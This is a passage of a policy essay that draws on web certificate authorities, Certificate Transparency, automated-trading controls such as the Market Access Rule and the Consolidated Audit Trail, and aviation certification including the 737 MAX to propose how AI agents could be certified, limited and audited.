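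In October 2026 a security researcher reported that eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, had created eight signing keys with almost no randomness, so anyone could work them out and forge certificates. Google immediately blocked the affected website-signing keys. It later stopped accepting new certificates under eMudhra's last remaining root because the company had not shown that its other keys were safe. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* gives the details.

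None of these four removals began with an audit. Audits may have prevented other failures that nobody heard about, but an auditor who tests a sample once a year is less well placed to find problems than outsiders who can search every certificate at any time.

### Certificate Transparency and the hash tree

The public logs that exposed Symantec belong to a system called Certificate Transparency. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends its contents to several logs run by different organisations. Each log returns a signed promise to publish the entry, usually within a day, and the authority attaches these promises to the certificate. Chrome has required them for all new certificates since 2018. An attacker can still trick an authority into issuing a false certificate, but it will not work in Chrome without signed promises to publish it. The bank can use software called a monitor to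 watch the logs for certificates in its name.

The logs are append-only, so their operators can add entries but cannot change or delete old ones without detection. They rely on a hash function, which turns any data into a short number. With a good hash function, nobody can alter the data without changing the number.

In a toy example, a log holds four certificates, A, B, C and D, whose hashes are 17, 42, 63 and 88. The log combines two hashes by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits.

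A and B: 3 × 17 + 7 × 42 = 345, which gives 45

C and D: 3 × 63 + 7 × 88 = 805, which gives 05

Root: 3 × 45 + 7 × 5 = 170, which gives 70

The log signs and publishes the root (70). To show that C is in the log, it supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of D's hash (88) and the combined hash of A and B (45). Anyone who has C can repeat the last two calculations and check that they arrive at 70. If the log secretly replaced C with a certificate whose hash was 64, the root would become 91 and the proof would fail.

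The log's operator must also show that it has not rewritten old entries as the log grows. Suppose it adds four more certificates whose combined hash is 31. Combining this with the old root, 70, gives 3 × 70 + 7 × 31 = 427, so the new root is 27. A monitor that saved the old root needs only the 31 to check that the new tree contains the old one unchanged.

Someone could easily cheat with two-digit numbers, so real logs use 256-bit hashes. The proofs stay small because each extra hash in a proof doubles the number of certificates the log can cover. In a log of a billion certificates, an inclusion proof needs about 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

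A dishonest log operator could still show different trees to different people, so monitors need to compare the roots they receive. Browsers usually check only the operator's signed promise, so others must check that the operator kept it. Someone also has to read the entries. Starting in February 2024, Fina, a Croatian authority that Microsoft trusted but Chrome and Firefox did not, issued 12 certificates without permission for an internet address belonging to Cloudflare. Cloudflare did not notice until September 2025, even though it runs a log itself.

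### Shorter certificates, by vote and by decree

A certificate can become misleading before it expires, for example if someone steals the private key or the site's domain name changes hands. The authority can revoke it, but browsers do not always detect the revocation. Limiting how long certificates last reduces the damage. In April 2025 the Forum voted to shorten the maximum lifetime in stages. Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* lists the dates.

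| Certificate issued | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Authorities must also repeat their checks more often. By the end of the schedule, each check of who controls a site's name will be valid for only 10 days, down from 398, according to *Voting Period Begins* (Clint Wilson, 2025).

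*Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3* (Zacharopoulos, 2025) reports that 25 of the 30 participating authorities voted in favour and five abstained. One of the five, TWCA of Taiwan, called the cut from 100 to 47 days "too drastic". TWCA feared that websites unable to automate renewal would give up encryption, according to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*.

The authorities may have agreed so readily because they knew what happened after an earlier vote. In 2019 they rejected a limit of about 13 months on certificate lifetimes that browser makers supported. Apple imposed the limit on its own the next year, and the other browser makers followed. Google announced a similar decision on 3 December 2026. On 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting authorities that sign with a type of key called ECDSA P-256, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). Affected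 websites have just over three months from the announcement to get new certificates.

Short certificate lifetimes would also suit fast-changing AI agents. But a computer can check control of a website's name in seconds, and testing a purchasing agent takes much longer. A workable compromise would be a full audit every year, with a certificate that lapses after a few weeks unless the agent passes a short automatic test, such as one that changes its spending limit during a negotiation.

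### Who could turn an agent away

In a similar regime for agents, AIUC and its competitors would act as certificate authorities, and vendors would take the place of websites. The companies that control access would publish lists of the certifiers they accept. They could stop accepting new certificates from a careless certifier while honouring its old ones for a time, as Chrome did with Entrust. A dangerous agent, however, would need to be suspended immediately.

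A gatekeeper with a browser's reach is hard to find for AI agents, because an agent can act through many different channels, while every visit to a website involves a browser.

| Gatekeeper | What it could refuse to do | How an uncertified agent could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| App store | Distribute the agent's app | Run on a server and work through a website |
| Cloud platform | Host the agent or list it for sale | Move to another host |
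| Payment network | Carry the agent's payments | Pay by bank transfer, or do harm without paying |
| Large website or marketplace | Let the agent log in or trade | Pose as a person using a browser |

For the company with the bad server order, the marketplace would be the best gatekeeper because it sees both agents and could require a valid certificate before accepting an order. Payment networks have wide reach and existing contracts with banks, but they earn fees on agents' purchases, which gives them a reason to be lenient. None of the four can do much about an agent that deletes its own deployer's files.

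The few leading model developers could cover some of these gaps by refusing to serve uncertified agents, wherever those agents operate. But vendors could switch to models that anyone can download, and the developers sell agents themselves.

Gatekeepers would also need to recognise each agent, which depends on the identity schemes that companies are developing. A certificate for one version of an agent is of little use if another version can present it.

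### What a public log of agents could hold

A log of agent certificates could list the vendor, the agent's version, the underlying model, the tools and spending authority that the auditor tested, the auditor's name, the expiry date and any suspension. It would not need to include customers' data. Buyers could check the scope of a certificate without asking the vendor, and researchers could see whether one auditor passes every vendor.

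The log should probably leave out deployers. Certificate Transparency has exposed the names of companies' internal systems and unannounced products, because its logs include every site's name. A public list of who uses which purchasing agent would similarly give suppliers useful information about their customers.

A deployer could still use a hash tree for private records by keeping its agents' actions in a private log and publishing only the root each day. In the dispute over the servers, it could show the supplier the entry recording the spending limit its agent had read, with an inclusion proof. The supplier could confirm that the entry dated from the day of the order without seeing any other purchase. Each entry would need a long random number added before hashing, or someone could guess likely limits until one produced the right hash.

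Entries in such a log could still be false or missing. Counterparties could deal with some omissions by refusing any order without a receipt from a log, as Chrome refuses unlogged certificates. Neither the agent nor its deployer should be able to alter the log that issues the receipts, to avoid DigiNotar's mistake.

It is less clear who would read the public log. A false certificate for google.com threatens Google, so Google has a reason to look for it. A vendor would look for forged certificates in its own name, but it would have no reason to report an auditor who had been too lenient with it. Someone would have to pay researchers to look for lenient audits.

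### The case for gatekeepers and the case against

Companies that control access can act in days and across borders. Chrome's decision on eMudhra applied to its users in every country without a treaty or new law, while French courts spent more than a decade on litigation over the certifier of PIP's breast implants.

But the same power can be used arbitrarily, because a handful of browser makers can end an authority's business and no independent body hears appeals. Browser makers do publish their evidence and reasons, unlike Visa in the Genesco case, and companies can set Chrome to trust a removed authority on their own computers. A 2024 European Union law limits browser makers' discretion by requiring browsers to recognise certain certificates from government-approved authorities, with an exception for security breaches. Hundreds of security researchers objected to an earlier draft because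 it could have stopped browser makers from removing a dangerous authority.

The stronger objection is that gatekeepers may judge their competitors. Google runs a certificate authority as well as a browser. When Chrome removed Symantec, it exempted a few outside companies that issued certificates under Symantec's roots but ran and audited their own systems, according to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). By then, Google and Apple were the only companies left in this arrangement. The exemption was reasonable because Symantec's faults did not extend to their systems, but Google was deciding whether to exempt itself.

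Much more money is at stake with agents. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell agents and also run cloud platforms that their competitors need. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent was disguised as an ordinary browser on Amazon's site. Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying a competitor. Amazon has a legitimate interest in knowing which visitors are agents, but it also has its own shopping agents to promote.

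One safeguard would be to let a gatekeeper suspend an agent or a certifier immediately, on published evidence, and have an independent panel decide within weeks whether the suspension stands. The panel would slow down permanent removals, but the gatekeeper could still act on the first day, when speed matters most. This would be better than requiring gatekeepers to accept any agent that meets a published standard and to send their own agents to the same outside testers. Applied strictly, that requirement would have let Entrust keep its place for as long as it passed its audits.

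## Automated trading: limits, identities and records for software that acts

Browser makers took about a week to drop DigiNotar. A stock exchange needs a much faster response, because faulty software there can lose hundreds of millions of dollars in a single morning. Regulators have dealt with fast software from competing firms in a shared market since the crash of October 1987, which many people blamed partly on computerised selling. They wrote many of their rules after specific disasters.

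### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that handled about 10% of trading in American listed shares. Its router, SMARS, split a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for different exchanges. Knight had to update the router to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was due to open on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC's settlement order, describes what happened next, in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

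The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg once had a counter that stopped it from sending child orders when the parent order was complete. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

Knight began copying the new code to its eight servers on 27 July, a few at a time. A technician missed one server, which still had Power Peg. No procedure required a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

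At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems began e-mailing staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". The systems sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders no matter how many shares it had already traded. Staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, and it fell behind as trading grew. Staff then removed the new code from the seven working servers, and this started Power Peg on those as well.

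Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of others it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Other investors traded at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

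Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what the accident had already cost the firm, so it probably added little to Knight's reasons for being careful, though penalties matter more when the losses fall on someone else.

Knight's internal reviews had failed too. In 2011 its compliance staff listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked and concluded that Knight was following the rules. The staff did not ask what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. That October, another Knight system traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without checking whether others had similar gaps. An auditor who works through an AI vendor's list of safeguards could easily make the same mistake as the compliance staff and fail to ask what would happen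 if an agent malfunctioned.

### Limits outside the software

Knight had broken the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. Until then, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without checking the orders first. The rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to block any order that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must also block orders with implausible prices or sizes, and apparent duplicates.

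With limited exceptions, these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", as the SEC put it when adopting the rule, so a customer cannot raise its own limit. According to the National Law Review, brokers may use risk software from an outside supplier if they keep exclusive control of it and do more than take the supplier's word that it works. In its *Market Access Rule* guidance, FINRA, which oversees American brokers, describes firms that set unreasonable limits, use suppliers' tools without understanding them, or let an exchange choose the limits for them.

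The same principle would have prevented the bad server order. The purchasing agent read its spending limit once and relied on the old figure for days, but the company's own system could have checked the current limit before letting the agent commit. Because such a check runs outside the agent, it still works when a hidden instruction hijacks the agent.

A limit must also be hard to dismiss. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and accidentally created an order for $444 billion. The bank's hard limits blocked $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a pop-up containing 711 warnings, and the rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024. A person who has to approve hundreds of actions by an AI agent every day will probably start dismissing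 warnings too.

The Market Access Rule also requires the broker's chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's certificate for 2012 stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and the chief executive did not notice the difference. Patel's *SEC Settles Charges against Broker-Dealer Personnel for Violating Market Structure Rules* describes another case, in which the head of a Utah broker signed without being familiar with the rule. A signature gives the regulator a person to charge, but these cases suggest that it does little by itself to make the controls work.

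### Testing, kill switches and circuit breakers

The European Union's rules, in force since January 2018 under a law called MiFID II, regulate in more detail how firms build and run trading software. A firm must test an algorithm away from the live market before using it and after any substantial change. It must also run conformance tests with the exchange, and check each year that its systems can handle twice their recent peak activity. During trading, staff must monitor the algorithms and receive alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm also needs a kill switch that can immediately cancel all its unfilled orders.

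Every year, the firm assesses its own algorithms and controls. Its risk managers write a report, its internal auditors check it, and its senior managers approve it. The regulator can ask to see it. This process is more thorough than a chief executive's signature, but Knight's reviews show how much a firm can miss when it examines itself.

Alerts within five seconds might have saved Knight most of its money. The kill switch would have helped only if someone had used it early, because cancelling unfilled orders does not undo completed trades.

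Circuit breakers protect the market even when a firm's own controls fail. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. They pause again if the fall reaches 13%, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% and 13% pauses don't apply late in the day. The 7% breaker stopped the market four times in March 2020. A separate system prevents each stock from trading outside a band around its recent price, and pauses trading in that stock for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band.

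The index barely moved, so the market-wide breakers did not stop Knight. The New York Stock Exchange later cancelled trades in six stocks whose prices had moved by at least 30%, and Knight bore the losses on the rest.

A marketplace could build a circuit breaker for AI agents by tracking the share of orders that buyers or suppliers dispute. If that share jumped among agents running on one model, the marketplace could pause all of those agents. Since most vendors rely on three developers, one faulty model update could affect many vendors at once. The marketplace would have to know which model each agent uses, and it would sometimes block deployers whose agents were working properly.

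### The Consolidated Audit Trail

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell about 9% and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Regulators took almost five months to publish a full explanation, partly because they had to assemble records from many exchanges and brokers. The SEC proposed a single shared record on 26 May, less than three weeks after the crash, according to its *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*.

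The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) records orders for American shares and options, including changes, cancellations and trades. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how CAT links these records in a "daisy chain". For example, one broker might number an investor's order A1 and pass it to a second broker. The second broker numbers it B7 and sends it to an exchange, which numbers it X3. The central database uses the three firms' reports to link A1 to B7 and B7 to X3, then gives the whole chain a single number. If the second broker fails to report the link to A1, regulators see an order with no apparent origin.

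Putting events in the right order also requires accurate clocks. Brokers must keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, and those used for manual orders within one second. The SEC's latest proposal would write these tolerances into a federal rule and make firms keep synchronisation logs for three years, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Two clocks that are each within 50 milliseconds of official time can still differ by 100, so regulators cannot always tell which of two firms acted first. The European Union requires the fastest traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds.

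The SEC adopted Rule 613 in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016, but the exchanges did not report the system complete until July 2024. In 2016 the SEC expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the original budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. One reason for the increase is that the exchanges had planned for about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024.

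The people controlling the budget also had weak reasons to save money. Each exchange and FINRA had one vote, so four groups of affiliated exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers had no vote, although they pay two-thirds of the fees under the current funding model. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, the brokers' trade group, SIFMA, blames the cost overruns on funding and governance. A federal appeals court threw out an earlier funding model in 2025. Savings brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million, and in March 2026 the SEC approved further cuts, including shorter data retention, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026).

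Privacy caused another long dispute because the original plan required investors' names, addresses and social security numbers. The SEC dropped the social security numbers in 2020 and had removed names and addresses by January 2026. The database now identifies each customer by a code. Regulators can follow the code across brokers, but they have to ask a broker for the customer's name.

Some opponents want to remove ordinary investors' identifiers entirely. The American Securities Association, a trade group, cited a leak of SEC case files as evidence of the danger of keeping them (Randall, 2026, *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*). The leak is a good argument against storing names, but removing the codes as well would make it much harder to catch someone who manipulates a price through several brokers.

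In November 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 613, run the database itself and pay for it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would still report substantially the same information, as Randall (2026) explains in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

A central database of everything AI agents do would be even larger and more sensitive. An older American system, the electronic blue sheets, would be a cheaper model. Brokers keep their own records and send them in a standard format when a regulator asks, usually within ten business days. But the blue sheets cover only completed trades, so regulators can't use them to study orders that a trader placed and cancelled to mislead others. Companies using agents would also have to record blocked and abandoned actions, with reference numbers that let an investigator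 link one company's records to another's.

### The Legal Entity Identifier

An investigator also needs to know which company each record refers to. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, banks and regulators struggled to work out what it owed and to whom, because it consisted of thousands of legally separate companies that different databases identified in different ways. The G20 group of large economies later asked the Financial Stability Board to lead work on a worldwide code for identifying companies, the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI). The first codes appeared in 2012.

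An LEI has 20 characters and leads to a free public record of the company's legal name, address and, often, its parent companies. The last two characters are used to detect typing errors. In a simplified version, an issuer appends the digits 20 to the code 12345 because the result, 1234520, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. If someone mistypes it as 1235520, the remainder is 31 and a computer rejects the code.

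Since 2018, European investment firms have generally had to obtain a corporate client's legal entity identifier (LEI) before trading for it, which gave companies a strong reason to get one. But holders must renew their records every year, and many let them lapse, so the listed address or parent company may be out of date.

A Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) identifies a company but doesn't show which of its programs acted. European trade reports have separate fields for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and the one that carried it out. Records of AI agents would need two identifiers, one for the accountable company and one for the agent.

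### The server purchase as a trade

Suppose the company's manager lowers the purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 at 14:05:00. The agent already has $3,000 of other orders outstanding. At 14:05:20 it tries to accept the supplier's offer of servers for $14,000. The company could borrow most of the necessary fields and checks from trading.

| Trading field or check | Server purchase |
|---|---|
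| Company code | LEIs of the buyer and the supplier |
| Algorithm code | The agent's version and its underlying model |
| Person responsible | The manager who set the limit |
| Linked order numbers | Purchase request R1, agent's offer N4, supplier's order S9 |
| Timestamps | Limit changed at 14:05:00, acceptance attempted at 14:05:20 |
| Capital limit | $10,000, including outstanding orders |
| Price and duplicate checks | Price close to recent quotes, and no earlier order for R1 |
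| Result | Blocked for exceeding the capital limit |

The company's system adds the new order to the outstanding ones:

$3,000 + $14,000 = $17,000

This is above $10,000, so the system blocks the agent's acceptance. The old limit would have allowed the order. An $8,000 order would also fail under the new limit, because the total would be $11,000. Knight's position limits ignored outstanding orders, and an agent with the same kind of limit could overspend through many small purchases.

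The company has to run the check before the agent sends its acceptance, because by the time the bank makes the payment, the company might already have a binding contract. The timestamps need less precision than in trading. If the buyer's and supplier's clocks are each within one second of the correct time, they can disagree by at most two seconds, which is accurate enough to put events 20 seconds apart in order.

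### Where the comparison breaks down

The server order fits into these fields because it has a price, a quantity and a clear moment of commitment. An order for shares always has these too, and it is a short message in a standard format, so a computer can compare each part with a limit. But suppose the purchasing agent gets a discount by telling the supplier that the company will probably need 500 more servers next year. That message commits no money, and a simple filter cannot check whether the forecast is honest.

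Deployers can still set hard limits on anything they can count, such as files deleted, emails sent, customer records opened or helper agents started. These limits would stop an agent from repeating one mistake millions of times, though they would not prevent every bad action.

Share orders also reach the market through a limited number of brokers and exchanges, but an agent with a web browser and a company credit card could buy the servers from another website and avoid the check. The deployer can prevent some of this by keeping card numbers and passwords from the agent, so that each purchase has to go through the company's system. This is harder when the agent's job is to write and run code, because that may require wide access.

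Kill switches are also less straightforward for agents. A trading firm that cancels its orders knows which shares it still holds, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a customer database could leave some records in the old system, some in the new one and some in both. The deployer needs a tested way to undo or finish the work.

Testing also works differently for AI agents. A trading firm can replay a recorded day of prices and a conventional algorithm will respond the same way each time, but an AI agent may respond differently to the same messages. A vendor would also struggle to follow the European rule on retesting after a substantial change if the developer altered the underlying model without telling the vendor.

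Financial regulators had begun to address these problems by 2025. That April, the Bank of England warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. It also warned that firms using similar models could all trade in the same direction, which a limit on each firm would not prevent. Singapore's central bank included AI agents in the AI risk guidelines it proposed in November 2025. In January 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a review of how AI, including agents acting for customers, could change retail finance.

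In its December 2025 annual oversight report, FINRA gave the most practical advice. It warned that agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, or take so many steps that their decisions are hard to trace. It suggested that brokers restrict what agents can do and track their actions. Unlike the Market Access Rule, this advice leaves each broker to decide which restrictions are enough. A broker whose agent sends orders to an exchange must apply the Market Access Rule's limits, but no equivalent rule requires hard limits when the same agent e-mails customers or deletes files.

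## Aviation: certifying whole systems and learning from incidents

Aviation regulators make a manufacturer show that a design is safe before it carries passengers, because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air the way a trading firm can cancel its orders when software malfunctions. Their approval, called a type certificate, covers every aircraft built to that design.

### How a design gets its certificate

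In *How it Works* (2026), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes how it certifies aircraft designs. The manufacturer presents its planned aircraft, and the FAA lists the rules the design must meet, adding special conditions for features that existing rules don't cover. For each rule, the manufacturer proposes tests, analyses or inspections, and the FAA decides whether they would be good enough. Settling this before testing starts leaves the manufacturer less room to pick the tests it happens to pass.

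Inspectors then check that the prototypes match the design, and test pilots fly them. If the evidence is complete, the FAA issues the type certificate. The factory needs a separate production certificate.

Much of the evidence comes from failure analysis. Engineers list the ways the aircraft's systems could fail and classify each failure by its effects. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives a rough limit on the probability of failures in each class.

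| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure dates from the design of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the chance of a severe accident at about one in a million flight hours and blamed aircraft systems for roughly 10% of that risk. They assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk equally among them:

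1 in 1 million × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion

The number 100 was a convenient guess, but the FAA has kept the result because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe.

Engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of the parts, because one aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours. Suppose a catastrophe requires two sensors to fail during the same one-hour flight, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10 billion, which is within the limit of 1 in a billion. But if ice has a 1 in 10 million chance of blocking both sensors at once, the risk is 100 times the limit. The rules also forbid designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic.

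A vendor of AI agents could easily overlook a shared cause of failure. Suppose a second agent checks every purchase, and each agent misses 1 in 100 bad orders. The vendor might claim that only 1 in 10,000 gets past both, but if the agents run on the same model, they may well miss the same orders.

These calculations do not work well for complex software, because engineers cannot test every state it might enter. The FAA instead accepts a disciplined development process, with stricter demands where a failure would do more harm. For critical flight software, engineers trace the code back to written requirements. Nobody can trace the billions of numbers inside a language model this way, although a vendor could trace the ordinary software around the model.

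A manufacturer cannot freely alter a certified design. The FAA's *Original Design Approval Process* explains that a major change goes through a separate approval. A minor change is one with no appreciable effect on strength, reliability or anything else that matters to safety. For either kind of change, the manufacturer must check whether its original failure analysis still holds.

### Delegation and the 737 MAX

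Stein and colleagues found public bodies heavily involved at every stage of aviation audits, but the FAA does not make every compliance decision itself. It delegates some of these decisions to certain employees of the manufacturer, who judge on its behalf whether parts of the design comply. These employees know the aircraft well, and the FAA could not easily replace them. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees to do all the work itself.

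These employees are in a harder position than an outside auditor who may lose a contract for annoying a client, because a Boeing engineer who rejects a Boeing design may annoy their own manager. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of responding Boeing employees who did this work said they had perceived undue pressure. About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 of these employees.

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017 as a change to the 737, a 1960s design. The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. At first MCAS was meant to work only at high speed, and it needed signals from two kinds of sensor. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the tail about four times as far, and made it rely on a single sensor that measured the angle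 of the wing to the oncoming air.

Boeing had classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would correct it within seconds. This classification let Boeing rely on one sensor, because the rules prohibit single points of failure only where the result would be catastrophic. Yet in an earlier simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

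In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after a similar fault. The two accidents killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the model worldwide.

American accident investigators found that Boeing's simulator tests had covered the unwanted tail movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it. In a real failure, the pilots also faced a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude warnings, but Boeing had assumed they would cope just as well. The FAA still considers it unfeasible to assign a probability to crew errors. Vendors who count a person's approval as a safeguard should at least test how often people notice a bad order.

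Delegation made the mistake harder to catch. By late 2016 the FAA had handed 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing. An international panel of regulators concluded that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, spread among groups that did not share it. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for training requirements, though a jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud.

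The FAA had been moving towards even more delegation. In May 2017, two months after certifying the MAX, the FAA and industry published a guide to help manufacturers achieve "progressively less direct involvement of the FAA" in their compliance work.

### The 2020 reform

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve each employee to whom it delegates work at large manufacturers and penalizes managers who interfere with those employees. The FAA must also review the manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating findings on critical new features. In 2024 guidance under the Act, the FAA asks manufacturers to document failure modes and the time pilots need to respond to them. A rule issued in August 2024 also requires manufacturers to eliminate significant hidden failures where practical.

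In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it in place. The fault was in production, so it doesn't show that the reform of design approval failed. But a review ordered by the Act reported the next month that Boeing employees doing delegated work could still face retaliation. The FAA limited production and put more inspectors in the factories. In September 2025 it restored some of Boeing's authority to issue final safety approvals for individual aircraft, which it had withdrawn after the crashes and later production problems.

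Any regulator of AI developers would probably have to delegate too, because so few people understand the systems. The 737 MAX case suggests that the regulator should still decide for itself how much harm a failure could do and whether a change is important, since Boeing's answers to those questions determined how much scrutiny everything else received.

### Audits that miss the connections

An AI agent also depends on parts that different organisations build and test separately. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) looked for AI audits that examine how such parts work together. They searched six databases in November 2024 and added papers from their own collection, which gave them 4,259 documents. After removing duplicates, reviewers screened the rest and kept 58.

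The audits looked for problems in three places, illustrated here with the server purchase. The first is between parts of a single system, such as the company's access system and the agent that looks up its spending limit there. The second is between the system and its surroundings, including the manager who approves orders. The third is between AI systems, for example when a developer's model update changes how the vendor's agent behaves.

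Of the 58 documents, 40 assessed technical performance, but only six assessed compatibility, meaning whether the links between components work properly. Five assessed completeness and four assessed oversight, the other two qualities that Davis and colleagues consider specific to integration. Some documents claimed to audit a system but reported only its model's accuracy. Such an audit could pass the server buyer's agent even though the agent never rechecked its limit.

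Audits spanning several companies were especially weak. They usually examined the developer's model and the finished product separately, and rarely had the two companies trace a problem between the model and the product. About three-quarters of the audits were internal, partly because outsiders could not get the access they needed.

These figures may understate what auditors do in practice. Davis and colleagues searched mainly academic databases and excluded ISO standards, and nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit without applying an existing method. The search also ended before AIUC-1 appeared in 2025. But AIUC-1's required tests would probably have missed the changed spending limit too, so the gap extends beyond academic papers.

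### Learning from accidents and near misses

Certification can't anticipate every failure, so aviation also has an organised way to learn from them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot write aviation rules or fine anyone. It is independent of the FAA, so it can freely criticise the FAA's decisions. No comparable body would investigate the bad server order. The marketplace's dispute process might decide who pays without finding out why the agent overspent.

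Waiting for accidents to reveal hazards puts lives at risk. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

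The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to use the reports against the people who sent them. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that pilots were still wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in April 1976.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the sender for details. They remove anything that could identify the people involved, return the strip with the sender's name as a receipt, and destroy the original. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* notes that the ASRS cannot fix a hazard itself. It alerts whoever can, such as an airport with confusing markings. NASA now receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month. In total, it has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than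 8,150 alerts.

Pilots also get limited immunity. If a pilot reports a violation to NASA within 10 days and the FAA learns of it from another source, the FAA can still record the violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) also requires that the violation was accidental, that the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years, and that the case did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names included.

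The number of ASRS reports does not give an accident rate. People choose whether to report, several may describe the same event, and NASA does not verify their accounts. Reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic had cut air traffic, so the drop is little evidence of a change in safety. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, describes another programme in which violations fell from six in January to none in June. The foundation that runs it warned that employees might have reported less. The FAA advises using ASRS reports to identify hazards and generally not to measure trends.

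### AI incident databases and reporting duties

Existing AI incident databases mostly collect failures that have already become public. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, has catalogued more than 1,000 cases, largely from news stories. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that scans the news automatically. In 2024 MITRE, an American research organisation, started a scheme that lets companies share incidents with identifying details removed, which is closer to how the ASRS works.

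Governments have also begun to require reports.

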